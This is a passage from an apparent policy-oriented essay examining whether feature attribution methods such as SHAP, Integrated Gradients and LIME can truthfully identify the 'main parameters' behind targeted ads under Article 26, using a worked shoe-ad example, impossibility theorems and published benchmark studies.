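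The third row compares the user with a typical user who has visited the shop but follows no running accounts and is online during the day. That person scores 10, so only two points remain to explain, and they come from being online in the evening. The last row compares the user with someone who is also online in the evening, so the time of day contributes nothing to the difference.

A sample of real users contains a mix of such baselines. If a fraction q of the sample has none of the signals and the rest have only the shop visit, each running signal gets 5q and the evening gets 2, so the evening has the largest share whenever q is below 40 per cent. The make-up of a comparison group that the user never sees can therefore determine which signal appears in the notice.

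Integrated Gradients has a further difficulty here. If the engineer treats A and B as quantities between 0 and 1, the score has a kink wherever A equals B, and its slopes for A and B do not exist there. The straight line from all zeros to all ones runs along that kink, so the software has to divide the credit by some convention. Moving A's baseline from 0 to 0.01 keeps A larger than B until the end of the line, so A gets 9.9 points and B gets none. Moving B's baseline instead reverses the result.

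Attribution methods can give different answers without any mistake in arithmetic. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some explain better than others. In one of their simulations, an input with an average value of 2 adds its own value to the outcome. Its gradient is about 1 in every case, but the average amount credited to it is 2 when the baseline is zero and 0 when the baseline is the average input values. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions. Its checklist for researchers includes reporting them, but ad notices do not usually have a place to state the baseline.

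Article 26's focus on the recipient suggests comparing the user with other people who could have received the ad, while recital 68's focus on the ad suggests comparing the ad with the runner-up in the auction. If the runner-up scored 11, the evening was decisive, because the shoe ad would have scored only 10 during the day and lost. If the runner-up scored 9, the time of day made no difference to what the user saw. The user is the same in both cases, and so is the shoe ad's score.

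### Whether "individually or collectively" settles the case

The words "individually or collectively" in the European Union's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation would help with the shoe ad if a court read them into Article 26. Removing both running signals, A and B, cuts the score from 12 to 2, so collectively they matter far more than the evening. Recital 24 of the same regulation also supports treating them as one parameter, because it includes "general criteria" as well as "specific signals" among parameters. Once the engineer merges A and B into "interest in running", leave-one-out and Shapley values both give 10 for running and 2 for the evening, measured against the all-zero baseline.

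The merger still leaves open which baseline to use. Compared with the typical user who has visited the shop, "interest in running" still gets 0 and the evening still gets 2. The word "collectively" also needs a limit on group size. All the inputs together account for the entire difference from the baseline, so without a limit a platform could always name "your activity" as the main parameter. A reasonable rule would be to name the smallest group that accounts for most of the score, which here is the pair of running signals.

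Finding that group is easy with three inputs. With 2,000 recorded actions there are almost two million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three, so a platform would have to define categories in advance, and its choice of categories would affect which one ranked first. The platform also can't safely discard inputs that look unimportant on their own. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 only when the flips differ. Knowing one flip doesn't help predict the outcome, even though the two flips together determine it.

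### The impossibility theorem

So far the engineer has known the formula, but a user or inspector who has only the attributions knows less about the model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what such a person can infer from attribution methods with two properties.

*Completeness* means that the shares add up to the difference between the user's score and the average score at the baseline:

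$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(b)]$$

*Linearity* means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the user's value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour under test near the user with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

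Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score. They see the attributions and apply any rule they like, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's *specificity* is its lowest probability of a correct answer across all the models in which the score would rise. Its *sensitivity* is the corresponding figure for the models in which the score would fall. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

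$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Studying the attributions cannot guarantee a better result than guessing. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, which already reaches the limit, and always answering "rise" also reaches it, with scores of 1 and 0.

A pair of one-input models shows why. Let x be the amount of running video a person watches, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and this user is at 1, and compare

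$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the user, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. But the slope of f is +1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 3 − 4x, which is −1 at the user's position. If the user watches a little more and moves to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. A person who sees only the attribution can't tell the two models apart. If they predict a rise 70 per cent of the time, they will be right 70 per cent of the time about f and 30 per cent about g.

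The general proof constructs such pairs by changing the model far from the user. Whatever the model's behaviour near the user, Bilodeau and colleagues can make the method produce any attribution this way. This works because SHAP and Integrated Gradients also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the user.

The result matters for ad notices because Article 26 requires platforms to tell people how to change the parameters. A platform might use SHAP to find that videos about running contributed most to the score and advise the user to watch fewer. But under g, cutting back slightly to 0.9 would raise the score to 1.08 and make the shoe ad more likely.

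### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns what a person can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but some later papers describe it too broadly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says it shows that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey say it proves that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

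It is also a worst-case result. A rule counts as failing if it fails for just one pair of models, and training might rarely produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection by averaging over a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for 25 to 50 per cent of these models. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to random guessing on most tasks.

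The theorem does not apply to models known to be linear, whose attributions describe their behaviour exactly, and it concerns questions about changes near the user. Attributions can be accurate for larger changes. In the one-input example, someone who gives up running videos altogether moves from 1 to 0 and loses exactly one point under both models, which matches the attribution. The gradient distinguishes f from g for a tiny change but would be a poor guide to the effect of giving up the videos.

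Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on changed inputs. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In one of their examples, an inspector wants to know whether changing ten inputs by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs detect more than 90 per cent of the models that are this sensitive, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that the inspector varies together.

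Questions about ads often take much less computation to answer. The platform can learn what the shoe ad would have scored without either running signal by setting A and B to 0 and running the formula again, but outsiders cannot do this without the model.

Running the model on one changed case reveals little about the rest of its behaviour. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the models that could have given a particular prediction. They call an explanation informative if the models it doesn't rule out form a less complex set, measured by how well the set's members can fit random labels. Gradients and counterfactual explanations ("the result would have differed if your income had been higher") fail this test for differentiable functions in general, and SHAP fails it for decision trees in general. For example,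 if a function is nearly a straight line but has tiny, steep wiggles, its slope at one point may reflect only a wiggle.

Explanations become informative if the developer also guarantees something about the model, such as that its trees are shallow, or that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the user. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such a guarantee, current explanations of single cases are meaningless for auditing. That conclusion is too strong for an ad notice. CK may learn almost nothing about other applicants from being told that her credit assessment would have been favourable at another address, but the statement can still be true and useful to her. It may not hold for her neighbour, or for CK a year later.

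### Correlated inputs

A model's inputs are seldom independent of one another. People who follow running accounts also tend to buy running shoes and visit running websites. An attribution method then needs a rule for what it means to remove an input, and researchers use two main rules for the v(S) in the Shapley formula:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

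The marginal rule fills in the missing inputs from the general population, while the conditional rule fills them in from people who share the known inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two rules agree only when the inputs are independent.

Suppose a model's score is 1 for people with a purchase record for running shoes and 0 for everyone else. The model does not use its other input, visits to a running website. Half of users have both the purchase record and the visit, and half have neither. For a user with both, the score is 0.5 above average. The marginal rule gives all 0.5 to the purchase record. The conditional rule gives 0.25 to each input, because anyone who visited the website also has the purchase record.

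*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same effect for a function of two correlated inputs that uses only one of them. A notice based on the conditional rule could therefore wrongly mention the website visit. The marginal rule avoids this mistake, but it averages over combinations that may never occur, such as a purchase record without a website visit. Training doesn't ensure that the model's output is reasonable for such combinations, yet that output still affects the shares.

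Raskutti and colleagues show that "irrelevant" has several meanings, which can differ when inputs are correlated. An input can be irrelevant because the model's formula never depends on it, because it adds no information once the other inputs are known, or because it is unrelated to the outcome even on its own. The website visit is irrelevant in the first two senses but not the third. Article 26's phrase "used to determine" fits the first sense best, so a platform could not defend the false mention by showing that website visits predict purchases.

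Redundancy also affects studies of which inputs matter across a whole population. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts how much an input improves predictions on its own with how much it improves them once all the other inputs are available. Two duplicate inputs can look valuable by the first measure and worthless by the second. Shapley importance divides their shared contribution between them, as it did with the two running signals.

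### Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

Now suppose that everyone who visits the shoe shop's site also follows running accounts, and the reverse. Three formulas then give every real user the same score, but they have different Shapley values against the all-zero baseline:

| Formula | Shop visit (A) | Running accounts (B) | Evening (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10·max(A, B) + 2·C | 5 | 5 | 2 |
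| 10·A + 2·C | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 10·B + 2·C | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The formulas 10·A + 2·C and 10·B + 2·C give different scores only to people with one running signal and not the other, and no such people exist. Someone who watched only which ads appeared could therefore never tell which formula the platform used. Yet the notice "because you visited this shop's site" is accurate for the first formula and a false mention for the second.

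Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a *Rashomon set*. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that such models often have markedly different attributions even when they agree on the output. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set".

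Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about ranking a model's inputs by their overall importance. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the model's own attributions, stable if it stays the same when engineers retrain the model, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. No ranking can be all three if retraining can change which of two correlated inputs, A or B, the model relies on more. A stable and complete ranking must put the same input first for every version of the model, but one version relies more on A and another more on B, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them. If the two inputs are fully interchangeable, two independently trained models will put them in opposite orders half the time. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

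The proposed solution is to average the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and report ties. This gives a stable description of what models of this kind tend to rely on, but the description could still be false of the model that chose a particular ad. If the platform used 10·A + 2·C, a notice listing shop visits and running accounts as equally important would contain a false mention.

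Article 26 does not require stability across retrained models, so the theorem does not make a truthful notice impossible. But companies such as Meta retrain some of their models continuously, so the main parameter for the same user and ad could change from Monday to Tuesday while the score stayed the same. The platform would therefore have to calculate the explanation from the version that chose the ad, and keep that version for an inspector to be able to check the notice later.

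An explanation can depend on the type of model as well as on the training run. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compares tree-based and linear models that classify every case in a dataset identically. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so it cannot reflect an interaction such as experience counting for more among educated applicants. A tree-based model can learn the interaction and divide the credit differently. According to the paper's theorem, this gap persists even with unlimited data if the real process contains an interaction, and disappears if all effects simply add up. The author calls the result "a characterization, not a universal law". Because the models agree on the class but may not agree on the underlying score, their explanations have more room to differ than those of the three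 shoe formulas.

### Which claims about main parameters survive

A platform can still make true statements about the shoe ad if it specifies what it is comparing. In these examples, the platform uses the original formula, 10·max(A, B) + 2·C.

| Statement to the user | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "We did not use your age in this score." | Yes. The formula has no input for age. |
| "Without your shop visit and running accounts, this ad would have scored 2 instead of 12." | Yes. One more run of the formula confirms it. |
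| "Your interest in running raised the score more than the time of day did, compared with people who show no such interest." | Yes, for that comparison group. |
| "You are seeing this mainly because it is evening." | It depends on the baseline and the runner-up ad. |
| "Unfollow running accounts and this ad will score lower." | No. The shop visit keeps the score at 12. |

Statements that the model did not use an input are the most robust. Leave-one-out, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values all give zero to an input that the formula never depends on, whatever the baseline. But an input can also get zero when the model does use it, as the shop visit does under leave-one-out. A statement that the model did not use age is also narrower than users may think, because other inputs can reveal a person's age.

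None of the theorems discussed here rules out accurate statements about how a specified change in the user's data would affect an ad's score, provided that the platform runs the change through the model that chose the ad. To say that the user would have seen a different ad, the platform also needs the runner-up's score, which the same change might alter.

An explanation can safely call something the "main parameter" without qualification when one input, or one natural group of inputs, comes first under every reasonable method and baseline. If the formula were 10·A + 2·C and hardly anyone else had visited the shop, the visit would come first whether the engineer compared the user with all eligible people or only with those online that evening. The theorems do not rule out such cases, but they do not show how common such cases are among real ads.

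## Laboratory tests of attribution methods

The shoe-ad formula is an invented case in which reasonable methods identify different main parameters. Researchers have made similar comparisons on models trained with real data, and also tested whether each method's result matches what the model does. Nearly all of these models are far smaller than the ones used to choose ads.

### How often methods disagree

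For the best-known comparison, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several attribution methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. All but one thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because each method has its own scale. They instead compared the top-ranked inputs, their order, and whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

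The researchers turned these habits into six measures of agreement between two explanations of one prediction:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top inputs that appear in both lists |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same direction |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same direction |
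| Rank correlation | How closely two orderings match, from −1 to 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of inputs that both explanations put in the same order |

Suppose one method's top three inputs for an ad are, in order, purchase record (raises the score), website visits (raises it) and age (lowers it). Another method lists website visits, purchase record and age, all raising the score. Feature agreement is perfect because both methods pick the same three inputs. Sign agreement is two-thirds because they differ on the direction of age, and rank agreement is one-third because only age has the same rank in both lists. Signed rank agreement is zero because no input matches in both rank and sign. Feature agreement is enough for a notice that names factors without ranking them, but advice on how to change the ads also needs the direction to be right.

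Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. Three were the gradient, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses a sample of input combinations. Of the other three, *Gradient×Input* multiplies each slope by the input's value, and *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case. The third, *LIME*, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most.

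Two of the datasets were tabular, with rows of named attributes, and so were the closest to ad-targeting data. COMPAS has seven attributes for each of 4,937 American defendants, and German Credit has twenty for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the methods agreed fairly well on which inputs were in the top five. This is weak evidence of agreement, because any two lists of five out of seven inputs must share at least three, and two random lists share 71 per cent on average. The methods agreed less on order and direction. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 gave negatively correlated orderings for several defendants.

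Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has more attributes. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum. The methods disagreed most on news text, where every word is an input. In most comparisons, two methods put fewer than 10 per cent of their top 11 words in the same positions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of inputs. If so, the methods may disagree strongly on ad models that use thousands of events per person.

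Their results on photographs are less discouraging. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the inputs were patches of an image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when the inputs were single pixels. The methods also differed, so the inputs alone may not explain the gap, but the results are consistent with the idea that a platform would get more consistent answers about broad categories than about single clicks.

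In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers chose which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient×Input in 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which may not be faithful because the model may not work as the engineer expects. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The sample was small, but it showed no sign of a common professional standard.

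### Real conflict or different settings

The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed on COMPAS, as did Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This pattern supports Koenen and Wright's view that the methods measure different things. Koenen and Wright, who reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS, put the gradient and SmoothGrad in one group because both measure sensitivity to a small change. Gradient×Input belongs to another group because it measures contributions compared with a fixed reference, in effect zero. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based methods form two further groups. Two methods can even give opposite signs without either being wrong. In the earlier one-input example, watching running videos had raised the score, although watching a little more would lower it.

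In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for telling a real conflict from a difference in settings:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as single events or whole categories.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for filling in missing inputs.
3. Measure each method's sampling error by running it again with more computation.
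4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the earlier steps matches.

To limit sampling error, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, and for COMPAS they calculated exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of inputs. But many of their comparisons fail the second step, because the gradient has no baseline. Their results therefore show that the choice of method matters a great deal, but they don't show that any of the methods describes the model incorrectly.

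The third step can change a conclusion. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict from twelve attributes whether a person earned more than $50,000, then froze it. Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using six banding schemes, and used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the model's predictions for the same 120 people. Patel also reran each method with nothing changed to measure how much the scores varied by chance. KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than this chance variation under all six schemes, but LIME's did so under only two. Without the reruns, the changes in LIME's score under the other four schemes could have been mistaken for an effect of the banding.

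Depending on the age-banding scheme, between 45 and 94 per cent of people had a large change in their KernelSHAP score for age while their predicted income class stayed the same. Yet the ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same. A notice that names the main factors may therefore be more stable than one that gives percentages. The experiment can't separate the effect of banding on the explanation from its effect on the model, because the model also received the rounded ages.

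Settings can also affect the results of a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from satellite images, warns that an area whose values match the baseline can score low even when it is important. In the shoe-ad example, being online in the evening likewise got no credit when the baseline user was also online then.

Saying that attribution methods answer different questions is a weaker defense of ad notices, because Article 26 does not specify which question to answer. American credit law gives firms slightly more guidance. A lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons", and under the official interpretation of the rule, these must describe factors "actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that the interpretation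 also gives two example baselines. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. This guidance narrows the choice but does not settle it, because lenders may use other methods.

Developers can also train a model so that the methods agree more. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, penalised neural networks during training for disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of input pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. On another dataset, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

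Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that agreement between explanation methods does not in itself make a model more interpretable. The methods may agree because the model has been pushed towards a weighted sum, for which the choice of method matters less. A platform could in principle accept a less accurate ad model to get less ambiguous explanations, but Meta's reported 3 per cent gain in conversions from a larger ranking system suggests what the platform would lose.

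### Sanity checks

Attribution methods can agree with one another and still reveal little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore asked whether an explanation depends on the model at all. They studied image classifiers using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the classification.

One check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other shuffles the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shirt may be labelled "shoe", and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Both resulting networks lack the real relationship between pictures and labels. If the attribution map stays the same, it can't be describing what the original network learned.

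The gradient and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed.

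Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input had mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, and mostly the same pixels had large scores. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so when the researchers took sign into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who only looked at the picture could have accepted it as an explanation of a network whose weights were random.

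A thought experiment can apply the same check to an ad notice. If a platform replaced its targeting model's weights with random numbers, a notice listing only the advertiser's criteria would stay the same. The notice could still state those criteria accurately, but it contains no information about what the model learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can decide the result of a sanity check. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image, so even a random network's map may highlight it. Similar maps for the trained and random networks then reflect how simple the image is, and do not necessarily reveal a fault in the method.

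Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of an image than a network with random weights. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so Guided Backpropagation passed the randomization check. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. An ad version would have the same weakness if it used people whose recorded activity was almost all about running, since nearly any method would then name running.

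The checks also leave a gap for tabular data. Sarpong and Commey's table of published results has no entry for SHAP or LIME. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) comes closer to filling this gap by comparing explanations across models with similar accuracy. LIME tended to identify the same dominant input for every model, whereas SHAP preserved more of the differences between them. LIME's consistency is a fault if the models rely on different inputs. Neither method was entirely right about which way the output moved when the inputs changed.

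### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

A more direct test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied this test to 30 sales histories, drawn at random from about 175,000. Masking parts of a history in the order of their attributions damaged the forecast much faster than masking them in random order, and the result held over five repeats. However, comparison with a random order is a weak test, because an explanation can rank the main factor third and still do much better than random.

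Removing a fact can also create combinations that never occur in the training data, such as a delivery confirmation without a purchase. The model's output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing fact had little influence on the original prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Hooker and colleagues showed that this effect alone can account for an attribution method's apparent success.

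Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher removes the highest-ranked inputs from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random removals. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, they no longer cause errors just by being absent from the training data.

But ROAR tests a different model from the one that made the decision. It measures whether the remaining data can replace an input, but Article 26 requires the platform to disclose what it used. In the earlier case, the same people visit the shoe shop's site and follow running accounts, and the platform uses 10·A + 2·C. After the researcher removes the shop visit (A), a new model can learn 10·B + 2·C from the running accounts (B) and be just as accurate. An explanation that named the shop visit would then get no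 credit under ROAR, although the visit supplied ten of the twelve points in the platform's score.

Removal tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published criteria for faithfulness and prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the researcher removes the named inputs. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the score survives when the researcher keeps only those inputs. The original shoe-ad formula, 10·max(A, B) + 2·C, is enough to make the two conflict. The user scores 12, and removed inputs are set to zero:

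| Input named in the notice | Score without it | Score with only this input |
|---|---|---|
| Shop visit | 12 | 10 |
| Evening | 10 | 2 |

"Evening" scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing the shop visit changes nothing while the running accounts remain. "Shop visit" scores higher on sufficiency, because it preserves ten of the twelve points. Both calculations are correct. A list of factors can mean that the result depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation must determine which claim to test. Dependence matters more to a user who wants to stop the ad, while the shop visit is the better answer for one who wants to know what the platform noticed about them.

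### Models with known drivers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using synthetic data. They choose a formula that generates the outcomes, leave some inputs out of it, train a model, and check whether an attribution method ranks the irrelevant inputs below the others. Koenen and Wright describe several such tests on tabular data. These tests work well for catching false mentions if the trained model also ignores the irrelevant inputs.

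Laboratory tests are less decisive about how to rank the relevant inputs. A researcher who knows the model's formula can tell which inputs matter, but the formula doesn't determine how to express each input's importance as a single share. Some tests treat the formula's slopes as the correct attributions and others use Shapley values, so a method does well when it measures the same thing as the test's standard. Koenen and Wright reject slopes as a standard for methods that divide a prediction among its inputs.

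A model may not learn the formula that generated its data, since it can rely on any of several interchangeable inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers that addresses this. The researcher plants a word that reveals the correct label, verifies that the trained model uses it, and only then checks whether the explanations rank it near the top. A platform could do the same with a copy of its ad model by adding an artificial signal. The result would show whether a method can find one strong, known signal, but not whether it can describe a mixture of thousands of weak ones.

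Results from one tabular dataset may not hold for another. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that removes one input at a time on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 inputs each. It measured the faithfulness, stability and complexity of the explanations. More accurate models did not always have better explanations, and explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and how its values were distributed. A platform therefore can't cite accurate click predictions as evidence that its explanations are good.

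### Tests on recommender models

Comparable tests of click-prediction models for ads are hard to find. The closest substitute is *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the American bank Capital One. It tested ten methods on models that use a person's history to make predictions. On data from a short-video app, the models predicted whether someone would watch a video for at least 18 seconds, which resembles the response predicted in an ad auction. On film ratings, they predicted the next film.

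To keep the removal test realistic, the researchers trained two models with the same design. They calculated attributions from an ordinary model, then tested them on a second model trained on histories with a random 5 per cent of events missing. They ranked the events in each history, split them into 20 equal groups and masked one group at a time. The faithfulness score is the correlation between a group's average attribution and the second model's average prediction without that group. The ideal score is −1, because the prediction then falls most when the highest-ranked events are missing.

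| Method | Videos, 100 events | Videos, 1,000 events | Films, 200 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Attention Tracing | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and Integrated Gradients did well throughout. Attention Tracing uses the weights with which a Transformer, a common type of neural network, combines the events in a history. Its scores shown here come from a plain Transformer, while those for the other named methods come from a convolutional network. With 100 video events, Attention Tracing gave the highest ranks to the events whose removal hurt the prediction least. It was among the best methods on film ratings, so a platform that tested it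 only on those would have missed this failure.

These are the most encouraging results for a notice about delivery, because they show that some methods can find the events that matter in a model of the right general kind. When the researchers deleted up to a quarter of the events at random, no tested method's attributions degraded by more than 25 per cent. But the scores are correlations between group averages over a whole test set, so errors about particular people can cancel out, and a score of −0.97 does not mean that 97 per cent of individual explanations are right.

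Using a second model also casts doubt on the results, because two equally accurate models can rely on different events. The test could therefore penalise an explanation that was true of the first model, or reward one that fitted only the second. Masking one group at a time can also miss duplicates, as removing only the shop visit did. Integrated Gradients used an all-zero baseline and the researchers masked events with zeros, so the method and the test measured nearly the same thing. This design is sensible, but a high score under it does not establish which baseline an ad notice should use.

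The study's models and histories were much smaller than Meta's, which limits how far the results carry over. The largest model had fewer than 750,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as Meta's trillion-parameter ranking system. The longest histories had 1,000 events, whereas Meta trains GEM on histories of up to tens of thousands of tokens. LIME and KernelSHAP did worse on the longer video histories, as did Grad-SAM, which weights attention by gradients, on the plain Transformer. Integrated Gradients did only slightly worse, but results from two history lengths are not enough to predict how it would perform on histories fifty times as long.

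The methods also scored past events, whereas notices use categories such as "your interest in running". The category chosen to describe those events could be wrong even if the attributions were right.

Platforms may choose faster methods to save computing time. Patel's KernelSHAP explanations took about 2.5 seconds each for a small model with twelve attributes, while Meta's ranking system returns results in about a tenth of a second. A platform could calculate the explanation only when someone opens the notice, if it has kept the inputs and the model version.

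## Explanations from a company with a reason to mislead

A platform may choose an attribution method because it is fast or because its answers cause the least trouble. The laboratory tests assume that whoever explains a model wants to describe it accurately. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this assumption is wrong in most situations where people ask for explanations. Their paper covers "post-hoc" explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has decided.

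### The argument from opposing interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial contexts. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer works closely with the doctors who use it, and both want the most informative explanation. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank benefits most from an explanation that nobody can contest.

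Lawmakers want explanations to build trust and to help people contest a decision or do better next time. An explanation must be true to serve these purposes. People in a long relationship have a reason to be truthful, because they may lose the other person's trust if they lie. A bank that refuses an applicant once and explains the decision once has much less reason to worry about losing that applicant's trust.

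A bank can mislead people about its model's decisions without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model contains no unique true reason for a decision, so the bank has to choose how to explain it. The bank chooses the type of model, the attribution method and its settings, and the reference data used as the baseline. An outsider can show that another choice would have given a different explanation, but that does not make the bank's explanation wrong.

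Bordt and colleagues demonstrate the effect of these choices on small public datasets and one artificial example:

| Provider's choice | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | Four methods explaining one person's predicted income from 12 attributes | SHAP gave the first attribute a large share, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, ranked the ninth highest |
| Counterfactual | Changes to a person's data that would reverse a credit-risk prediction | More than 100 valid explanations for each person |
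| Model | Two models that agreed on 94 per cent of diabetes predictions | Different SHAP values for a patient whom both classified the same way |
| Reference data | One person compared with their own group or with everyone | Almost all the credit moved from one attribute to another |

These demonstrations show that a provider can make choices that affect the explanation, and the disagreement between methods that Krishna and colleagues measured supports this. The demonstrations do not show how often a provider would find an explanation that suits it. The diabetes example is weaker evidence of deception than the others, because each explanation may be accurate for its own model.

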